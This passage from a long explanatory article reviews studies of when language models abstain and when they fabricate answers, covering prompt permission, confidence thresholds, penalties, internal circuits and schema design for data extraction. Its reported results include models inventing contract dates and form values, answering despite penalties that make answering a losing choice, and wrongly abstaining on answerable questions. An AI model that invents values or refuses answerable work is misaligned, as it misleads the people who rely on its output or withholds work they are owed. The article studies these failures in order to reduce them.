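(The 1 in the second row follows by subtraction from the total.) Across all 50 questions, the instruction lowered the rate of such answers from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5.

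More than half of GPT-4o mini's improvement comes from questions with contradictory sources. Without the instruction, the model picked one source on those questions and repeated its answer. That may be careless, but it isn't fabrication in the usual sense, because the answer appeared in the text. On the other questions, the instruction reduced unsupported answers from 9 in 30 to none, which is still a large change. However, zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, and all three models are old and from a single company.

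In the row with the demand for confidence, the instruction to abstain was in the system prompt, and GPT-4o mini followed it instead of the demand on all ten questions. Ten questions are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a model can keep following a fallback in the system prompt even when someone asks for a confident answer.

The instruction also made both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o wrongly abstain on one in ten answerable questions. How much this matters depends on how often the answer is missing in practice. Abstaining was correct for four in five questions in Hintsanen's test, but most contracts probably do state when they end. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, of which 950 give an end date and 50 don't. If GPT-4o mini's rates from the test held, the model without the instruction would invent a date for about 10 of the 50 (it made 4 errors in 20 on the two groups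 most like this case). With the instruction it would invent none, but it would wrongly report "No end date stated" for 95 of the 950.

A missing answer can do less harm than a false one. Somebody can fill in a missing date by opening the contract, which takes a few minutes, but nobody has a reason to check a false date, so the company may miss its chance to leave or find itself without a supplier. In this example, the instruction is worthwhile if an invented date does more than about ten times as much harm as a missing one, which seems quite plausible. Asking the model to quote the termination clause whenever it reports no date, as in the fallback instruction at the start, would make the check quicker. Permission to give no answer could easily do more harm than good in a task where errors matter little and answers are nearly always present, such as sorting newspaper articles by topic.

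### Does permission change the choice or only the threshold?

To see how permission could reduce false answers without improving the model's judgement, it helps to look at the decision itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the moment just before a model writes the first token of its reply. By then, the model has given a score to every token it could write. A few of these typically open an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin:

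Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention)

The model leans towards answering when Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining when Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used questions from three test sets, two of which supply a text to read. Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones to some extent. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

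Permission might lower this margin, Δ, by about the same amount for every question, so the model would answer only when it leaned more strongly towards answering. The ranking of the questions would stay the same, and the model would give fewer false answers but also fewer true ones. Or permission might lower Δ more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and the model would get better at choosing which questions to answer. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens. But they pushed the models towards abstention by other means, and the outcome looked much like a uniform shift.

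To locate the parts of each network that influence the margin, the researchers first attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to widen the gap in Δ between answerable and unanswerable questions. In one run they added pressure to keep every gate open, and in another they added pressure to close them all. The paper calls the parts whose gates resisted this pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of the parts tested. The parts that push the model towards answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that push it towards abstaining. The later parts are often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering that has already built up.

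When the researchers amplified the parts that favour abstaining, false answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, that is nearly one extra wrong abstention for every false answer avoided. Amplifying the parts that favour answering had the opposite effect, in a similar ratio.

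The models contained better information than this trade-off suggests. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the individual contributions of each part of the circuit, which the model itself adds together. This network made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and abstained on only 12.7% of the answerable questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from abstaining less often on answerable questions. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the paper's averages imply, the rate of false answers fell only from about 30% to 25%.

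This fits what Liu and colleagues found in reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before giving a final response. The researchers interrupted models that had failed to abstain and asked them to answer immediately. Models that had been repeating the same reasoning correctly answered "I don't know" in more than half of cases. Many models could also explain what was wrong with the problem, but the request for an explanation told them it was unanswerable, so this doesn't show that they could find the flaw without being told there was one.

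Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. AbstentionBench supports this finding, since the reasoning in its tests often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. The title of Liu and colleagues' paper describes the models as erring "knowingly", which is a stronger claim than the data support, because a classifier can extract information from a network that the network doesn't use to produce its output.

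The researchers then put the classifier to work. Whenever it indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, they inserted a reminder into the model's reasoning. The reminder noted signs that the question might lack information, ruled out assumptions, and told the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depended on something undefined. They also cut the reasoning short at that point. On the competition problems, the results were:

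| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before and after | Correct on solvable problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

The original prompt already allowed these models to abstain. They received a stronger version of that permission halfway through, and only when there was a specific reason for it. Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points, a far better tradeoff than the one-for-one exchange in Nguyen and colleagues' amplification experiment.

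Most of the benefit came from the reminder. For Qwen3-8B, the reminder alone raised abstention to 74%. Cutting the reasoning short without a reminder raised abstention to 59%, but also raised the share of invented answers from 17% to 30%, because the interrupted model often made up an answer instead of saying it had no solution.

A developer can't easily copy this method. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI don't offer to customers, and a classifier trained on examples, which here came from the same collection as the competition problems. The result does suggest that plain permission is weak partly because it comes at the top of the prompt, before the model has worked on the problem, and applies equally to every question.

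### Using disagreement as a signal

A cruder way to decide when to abstain needs only the model's answers. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Developers often split such questions into smaller steps to improve accuracy. The researchers asked the same questions with three styles of prompt, which they call direct, assistive and incremental. For the most capable models, splitting a question no longer improved accuracy much, but getting different answers from the three prompts was still a strong sign of error.

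One rule is to abstain if a model's answers to the same question disagree. This detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty did, without any further training or searching. It relies on the fact that a model tends to repeat what it has learned but vary what it invents. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The model never has to say "I don't know", because the program that compares the answers decides whether to abstain. The drawback is that every question has to be run several times.

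The approach misses errors that the model repeats. Hintsanen tested a similar filter, which blocks an answer if the model's replies vary too much between attempts or after a paraphrase, or if they share too few words with the supplied text. The filter wrongly blocked no answers to the ten questions whose answer was in the text, so it avoided the over-abstention that the written instruction caused. But when two sources contradicted each other, the instruction caught all ten cases, while the filter let through 7 of 10 answers from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o because these models kept choosing the same source.

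Adding the filter to the instruction didn't change the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 50 questions or recover the lost answer, so those results don't support Hintsanen's conclusion that the two methods work best together. The support comes from GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, which often ignored the instruction in the larger test. The filter blocked all the answers it gave when it did so.

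## Does stating the cost of a wrong answer make models abstain at the right point?

An instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure doesn't specify how unsure the model must be. A 60% chance of being right may be enough for a pub quiz but not for a contract. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing, and they propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and the prompt includes a scoring rule that makes this the best policy. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

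To see why this loss fits the threshold, let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this expression is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels and leaves *p* > *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, the loss is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. One with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The preprint prints this loss as 2 points, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out. That would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

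Conversely, a loss of *L* points implies a threshold of *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a loss of 1, 90% for 9 and 99% for 100. A developer can therefore choose the threshold from the harm that errors do. Suppose a false end date for a contract does ten times as much harm as a missing one. Giving a date that has probability *p* of being right then does 10 × (1 − *p*) units of harm on average, and leaving it out does 1 unit, so the company should want the date only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

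### The published version and its experiment

The preprint has since been published in *Nature* under a new title, with the same four authors and central argument. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) now prefer to state the rule as partial credit. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average if it answers, so answering is again the better choice when *p* is greater than *t*.

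In an experiment the article adds, the researchers gave the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%. They mainly wanted to know whether stating the scoring would favour a technique for reducing false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the technique reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the technique improved the scores of all four models at every threshold.

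The runs without that technique bear more directly on whether models follow the rule. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the stated number had some effect, but too little. According to the figures Moon quotes from the article, the models scored between −0.05 and −0.31 per question at a threshold of 75%, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 90%, on a scale where abstaining earns 0. Each would have scored higher by never answering. Gemini's −1.50 implies that it answered between 17% and 25% of all the questions wrongly, losing 9 points each time.

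### More abstention, but not at the threshold

Any mention of abstaining might make a model abstain more, so a rise in abstention can be misleading. Moon's study separates the effect of the stated number from that of the words around it. It tests 12 versions of small open models, taking OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 (3 to 8 billion parameters) at three stages of training each. It then checks the results on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions come from TriviaQA and PopQA, and all have known answers.

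The basic prompt uses the rule from the Nature article. It tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below *t*, and that abstaining earns *t* of a correct answer. A second version adds the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On 500 questions, the 12 versions abstained at these average rates:

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
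| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention by 71 points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model already abstaining on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. Four of the additional models had more room, since they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, but raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

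The phrasing of the rule also mattered more than the number in it. Moon tried several wordings with the same threshold of 75%, and one with no threshold:

| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Basic rule, preceded by a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Basic rule | 20% |
| Lose 3 points for a wrong answer, as in the 2025 preprint | 24% |
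| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no threshold) | 55% |
| Basic rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Permission to say "I don't know", without a number or points, produced more abstention than every version of the threshold rule except the one with the extra line. A developer who saw only that last row might conclude that the models had become suitably cautious at 75%, when they were about as cautious at 50% and 90%.

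In that format, the models' answers suited neither threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, so they were withholding many answers that had a better than even chance of being correct. At 90%, they answered 8% and got 81% right, below the required accuracy.

A model that declines a question at a 75% threshold should also decline it at 90%, provided its estimate of its chance of being right stays the same. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 versions broke this pattern on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions across five thresholds. Moon doesn't treat every reversal as a failure to follow the instruction, because the stated threshold could change the model's estimate, and some decisions may be noise.

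Moon also tested whether models would follow the rule if they knew their chances of being right. Each model was shown its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means strict compliance and 0 means that the threshold has no effect, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They scored 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question without showing an actual question or answer. Two larger models responded much more to the supplied probability, with Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers in the "I abstain" format, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 points, so being able to compare two numbers in a prompt evidently isn't enough to make a model follow the rule.

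A good score at a single threshold doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 75% under the basic rule, well above the score for always abstaining. But its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold (40% of questions at 50%, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%), so it seems to have had a fixed policy that happened to suit the middle of the range.

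Moon's conclusions are best supported for small open models and short factual questions. The frontier models in the Nature article abstained more at higher thresholds, so larger models may respond better, but a rise in abstention doesn't show that individual decisions were consistent. Moon also tested a wording that stated penalties instead of partial credit, but only in a small test, which suggested similar performance.

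### Penalties of up to 100 points

Even large penalties may not make models abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on school maths, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, stated a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their expected score. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. At a loss of 100 points, a model that answers everything with 90% accuracy scores an average of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no particular advantage.

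The experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues is evidence that stating a larger penalty for wrong answers has little effect. Zong and colleagues found much the same with I-CALM, where the size of the penalty mattered far less than the reward for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues also suggest that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. That goes too far, because the results from Moon and from Zong and colleagues show that a one-line permission to abstain can make some models abstain on most questions.

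A model could also answer despite a penalty because it is confident enough to justify the risk. A 10-point penalty implies a threshold of 91%, so a model that is 95% sure should answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, checked for this by asking models for their confidence as well as their decision, with penalties of up to 100 points. They then calculated how often the models' decisions were the best ones given their stated confidence.

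On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models' decisions about whether to answer often contradicted their stated confidence. With penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67%, but only 26% of its decisions were right given its stated confidence. GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51%, and 19% of its decisions were right by the same measure. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The penalties also didn't lower the confidence the models reported.

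Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify answering at that penalty. This raised the average score of each of the ten models in their table. GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.537 to −0.087, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

They conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. This test supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. All ten scores were still negative after the correction, so discarding every answer would have scored higher. The stated confidence was also badly inflated, differing from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Much of the gain may simply come from abstaining more often on a test where most answers were wrong.

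### How a model can use confidence and ignore the threshold

Abstention may still be related to confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o first had to choose an option. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to that option, rescaled to match its actual accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

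GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty or topic did. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt didn't mention a threshold, but it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, along with the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

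The abstentions were nevertheless poorly chosen. GPT-4o got 63.7% of all questions right when it had to answer, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could later abstain. If its preferred options had stayed the same, which they did about 82% of the time, roughly 40% of its abstentions would have withheld a wrong answer, compared with 36% if it had abstained at random. The confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the abstentions did, so it can't be the only factor in whether the model abstained.

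To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers measured how the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

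This is good evidence that something in that activity controls abstention, but it doesn't establish that this something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining. The difference they extracted could therefore partly represent a tendency to answer regardless of the chance of being right. Consistent with this, going from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence nearly tripled the number of answers, while the accuracy of those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

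Even if a model's confidence fully determined when it abstained, the threshold stated in the prompt could still have no effect. For example, a model might always answer when its confidence is above 70%, whatever the prompt says. Given four questions with confidences of 95%, 80%, 60% and 30%, it would answer the first two. That is correct if the stated threshold is 75%, but at 50% it should also answer the third, and at 90% it should answer only the first. To follow the instruction, the model would have to change its cutoff to match the stated threshold.

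GPT-4o's cutoff did move when Kumaran and colleagues stated thresholds from 0 to 100%, but not to the right place. Their fitted equation, leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, puts the point where the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at

confidence = (stated threshold + 97.6) / 1.80

with both in percent. Told to use a threshold of 10%, the model had an actual cutoff of about 60%. Told 50%, it had one of about 82%, and told 75%, about 96%. The transition was also gradual, so the model often answered below its cutoff and abstained above it. A threshold of 10% should never have led to any abstention, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at that setting.

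GPT-4o may have responded more than Moon's models because it is larger, or because its prompt broke the task into steps. That prompt told the model to choose an answer, rate its chance of being right without writing the rating down, and then compare the rating with the threshold.

The same prompt worked poorly for Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when first given the option. The results therefore describe how confidence relates to abstention when the model and prompt produce a fair number of abstentions, and are weaker evidence about whether a developer's first attempt at a threshold would work.

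The researchers had used 1,000 other questions to rescale the confidence scores that predicted abstention so well. A model that tries to follow the rule while answering a single prompt can't make that correction. If it is right only 60% of the time when it estimates 90%, it will answer too often at a 75% threshold, even if it compares its estimate with the threshold perfectly.

### Taking the decision out of the prompt

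A developer can instead make the model answer every question and let a program apply the threshold. In the version that Moon tested, the model sees its answer in a new conversation and judges whether it is true or false. The program takes the probability that the model assigns to "true", corrects it using questions with known answers, and keeps the original answer only if the result exceeds *t*. For the 12 small models, this gave a very different pattern from the "I abstain" line:

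| Stated threshold | Answered with "I abstain" line | Accuracy | Answered with external threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

As the threshold rose, the program's coverage necessarily fell and its accuracy rose. But the gain in score was clear only at the 50% threshold. At 75% it was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 90% both methods scored about the same as always abstaining.

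The correction is essential, and it needs enough labelled questions. With OLMo 3 and a threshold of 75%, the uncorrected probabilities did far worse than always abstaining. A correction based on 100 labelled questions still did slightly worse than abstaining, and one based on 200 did slightly better. The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones users will ask. When Moon based the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the program answered too many of them and again scored below always abstaining at 75%.

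Training can also change the point at which a model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths, each with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. The copy with no penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong and hardly ever abstained. The copy that lost 10 points per error got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34.4%. Under that 10-point penalty, the first copy would score about −0.25 per problem and the second about +0.35. Stating penalties in the prompt produced no comparable change in the 11 frontier models, although they were tested on different questions.

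But each of these copies has a single built-in level of caution. When the researchers trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it abstained more as the penalty rose, but only slightly, and it didn't match the specialised copies.

Moon had similar trouble after training OLMo 3 on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold not used in training, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, the model answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of 75%, also asking this model to keep its reply to a few words raised the share of questions it answered from 5% to 93%.

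## Do null values and "none of these" options stop models from filling gaps?

A threshold for abstaining is useful only if the model can abstain. In data extraction, the developer's schema lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. The model often can't abstain because the schema can require a value for every field.

The three versions below of a small schema for supply contracts differ only in the field end_date. The last column shows what a valid reply can contain for the contract that never mentions an end date.

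| Version | supplier | start_date | end_date | Valid end_date for this contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | text | date | date | Some date, such as 2027-02-28 |
| Nullable | text | date | date or null | null |
| With "not documented" | text | date | date, null or "not documented" | "not documented" |

In the last version, null can mean that the contract explicitly has no end date, and "not documented" can mean that the contract doesn't specify whether it has one. The nullable version uses null for both.

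If software enforces the required version, the model can't return null for a missing date, even if the prompt tells it to. The nullable version lets the model report honestly that the date is missing, but the model can still invent one. The extraction studies below don't directly measure how often this would happen under each version. They score nulls, or compare prompts that all allow a "not documented" value, but they don't run the same schema with and without that option.

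### Placeholders where null is forbidden

Developers can't always change a schema, for example when an older database accepts only dates. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a test from Apple of how well models turn images into structured data, handle this with placeholders. Their prompt lets the model return null only where the schema explicitly allows it. For any other required value that the model can't find, the prompt prescribes a default. Applied to contracts, the rules would work like this:

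| Type of field | Placeholder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | # | supplier: # |
| Date | 1970-01-01 | end_date: 1970-01-01 |
| Number | 0, or the lowest value allowed if the schema sets a minimum | notice_days, minimum 30: 30 |
| True or false | false | renews_automatically: false |
| Fixed list | The first option | governing_law, from England or Scotland: England |

The prompt presents these rules as a way to "never hallucinate values", and they work for text, since nobody will mistake # for a supplier. The date placeholder, 1 January 1970, is riskier. A person may recognise it as a common computer default, but a program that looks for expired contracts will treat it as real. The other three placeholders are plausible answers. A reader who sees a notice period of 30 days cannot tell that the contract gives none, so the rule produces the kind of false entry it is supposed to prevent.

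Feng and colleagues used the same placeholder rules to generate their reference answers, so a model that follows the rules matches the expected output on their test. A company's database doesn't follow those rules unless someone builds them in. A developer who has to use placeholders could choose values that never occur in real data, or add a field that lists which entries are placeholders.

### Omission and hallucination in the scores

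An extraction model can invent a value for a field that the document leaves blank, which researchers in this area call hallucination, or return nothing for a value that the document contains, which they call omission. A null option should reduce hallucination but may increase omission.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named ExtractBench, treat these mistakes differently. *ExtractBench* from Contextual AI (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a field with a value, a field with an explicit null and a field missing from the reply. It classes an error as hallucination if the model gives a value where the correct entry is null, and as omission if the model leaves out a field that has a value in the document. The paper's definition doesn't explicitly cover a model writing null when the document has a value, which is the mistake a null option is most likely to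 cause.

Despite this scheme, the paper reports no rate for either kind of error. Six models tried to extract data from 35 documents, and only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. The results therefore mostly concern replies that failed as a whole, such as those that were empty or had a comma in the wrong place. The prompt called for "all the required information" but included no instruction for what to do if some of it was missing.

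The other benchmark does include a fallback instruction. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, work from LlamaIndex, tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents. The general-purpose commercial models and the coding agents all received the instruction to use null for fields not present in the document. The scoring rules for single fields are simple:

| The document | The system returns | Score |
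|---|---|---|
| States a value | The same value | Correct |
| States a value | A different value | Wrong |
| States a value | null, or no field | Wrong |
| Leaves the field blank | null, or no field | Correct |
| Leaves the field blank | A value | Wrong |

Crediting a correct null improves on tests that reward only filled fields, since a system gains nothing by guessing. But the overall score doesn't distinguish omission from hallucination, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company that pays invoices from the output. On the forms that people checked by hand, about 84% of the verified fields had a marked location on the page, and most of the rest were blank. Suppose a form has 84 filled fields and 16 blank ones. A system that reads every filled field correctly but invents values for all 16 blanks scores 84%. A system that leaves the blanks empty but also returns null for 16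 of the filled fields gets the same score if it reads the other 68 correctly.

Reporting two separate error rates would show the difference. The first system invents a value for 100% of the blank fields and wrongly returns null for 0% of the filled ones. The second invents a value for 0% of the blank fields and wrongly returns null for 19% of the filled ones (16 of 84). Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex report precision and recall, which often help to separate such errors, but under their rules a mistake on a single field lowers both equally. The two numbers differ only when a list, such as the rows of a table, has missing or surplus records.

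They describe invented values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, and one of their examples shows both mistakes on the same page. The document is a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. It gives an overall status for each claim but leaves the status of the individual service lines blank:

| Field | Correct | GPT-5.4 Nano | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Datalab |
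|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line: amount allowed | 716 | 716 | Nothing returned | 716 |
| First line: status | null | A heading from elsewhere on the page | null | "APPROVES", copied from the claim |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Code were both instructed to use null for absent fields. GPT-5.4 Nano filled the blank field anyway, and Claude Code left out an amount that was printed on the page. Datalab, a specialised extraction service, copied a real value into the wrong field, which is harder to catch than an invented value because the word appears in the document. These examples come from a single page chosen by a company whose own product gets all the selected fields right, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are.

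### What enforcement and checking add

Software that enforces a schema can reduce the share of valid outputs. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with each provider's enforcement feature switched on, that share fell from 51% to 37%. They suggest that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult field or write null, but enforcement forces it to produce every required field.

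That may happen, but it explains little of the drop. Valid outputs fell by 30, and 26 of the 30 lost were CVs, for which all three providers rejected the schema. Results on the other documents were mixed. GPT-5's score on loan agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. The experiment also didn't vary which fields accepted null, so it can't show how much forced filling contributed.

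A program can also look for invented values after the model has replied. Shrimal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PARSE*, a system from Amazon, check that every required field is present, that each value can be found in the source text and that it obeys the schema's rules. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. For the contract with no end date, a schema that insists on a date leaves no reply that can pass. Leaving out the date fails the first check and inventing one fails the second. A nullable field would resolve this, provided that the second check ignores nulls. (A strict search of the text would also reject an end date that the model correctly calculated from a start date and a term.)

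These checks improved accuracy far more than rewriting the schema did. On a set of web pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 24.5% right with the original schema, 31.4% after another part of PARSE had rewritten it, and 89.2% with the original schema and the checks. On retail conversations, the figures were 75%, 77.1% and 88.6%. The rewriting changed descriptions, structure and validation rules together, so the small gain from it can't be attributed to any one of those changes.

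### Separating "no" from "not documented"

A plain null isn't precise enough for many fields. A doctor who reads that a patient has no cognitive impairment will assume that someone considered the question. Although "no" may look like the absence of a finding, it is a fabricated finding if the record never mentioned cognitive impairment.

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, studied this distinction in discharge summaries from an American hospital. For each of 17 items, such as kidney injury or a referral for palliative care, the model had to answer "yes" if the summary affirmed it, "no" if the summary explicitly denied it and "not documented" if the summary did not mention it. One prompt explained the task in prose, another told the model to quote evidence first, and a third presented the task as a questionnaire. Two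 OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, processed 1,500 summaries with each prompt, at settings meant to remove random variation.

The study has no human-checked answers, so it measures agreement between runs instead of accuracy. Its measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two prompts each produce "not documented" for 90% of summaries and "no" for the rest. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

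Murin then relabelled the replies by merging "no" and "not documented" into a single answer, "not yes". These are the median kappas:

| What changed between runs | Three answers | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with the small model | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Prompt, with the large model | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Model, with the same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Changing the model altered the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. The three prompts gave more consistent answers with the larger model only after Murin merged the two negative answers.

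In a larger sample of 6,500 summaries, Murin counted 24,523 disagreements between prompts. In 68.6% of them, one prompt produced "no" and another "not documented". Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". So changing the prompt mostly affected whether the models judged that a summary denied something or just didn't mention it.

Merging two answers always removes the disagreements between them, so part of the rise in agreement is automatic, as Murin acknowledges. The merged results also come from relabelling old replies, and a model offered only "yes" and "not yes" might have answered differently.

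The study also can't show which prompt was right. If a summary describes a patient as alert and oriented, one reader may count that as denying cognitive impairment and another may not. The roughly 7,200 disagreements between "yes" and "not documented" are more worrying, because in each case one reply either invented a finding or missed one. Without checked answers, nobody knows how many of each error there were.

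The larger model had particular trouble with some items. For kidney injury, its kappa across prompts was about 0.40 lower than the small model's with three answers, but 0.06 higher after merging. Its additional disagreements must therefore have been between "no" and "not documented". (One passage in the paper attributes this pattern to confusion in the small model, but that would have moved the difference in the opposite direction.)

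A prompt's wording can change when a model answers "not documented". The questionnaire prompt at first differed systematically from the other two. For example, it produced "no" for cognitive impairment where they produced "not documented". After two rounds of automatic rewriting, the disagreements that Murin had targeted fell from 547 to 75 on the 150 summaries used for the revision. The prompts were then more consistent with each other, but they could all have been wrong in the same way. The revised questionnaire still tended to record a patient's mental state as "intact" in some cases where the prompt that asked for quotations produced "not documented".

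Murin suggests merging the negative answers where users don't need the distinction, and otherwise using a separate field to record whether the information is documented. For the contract, one field could hold the end date and another could record whether the contract addresses it. This design seems sensible because each field covers a single question, but Murin didn't test it.

### Choosing from a fixed list

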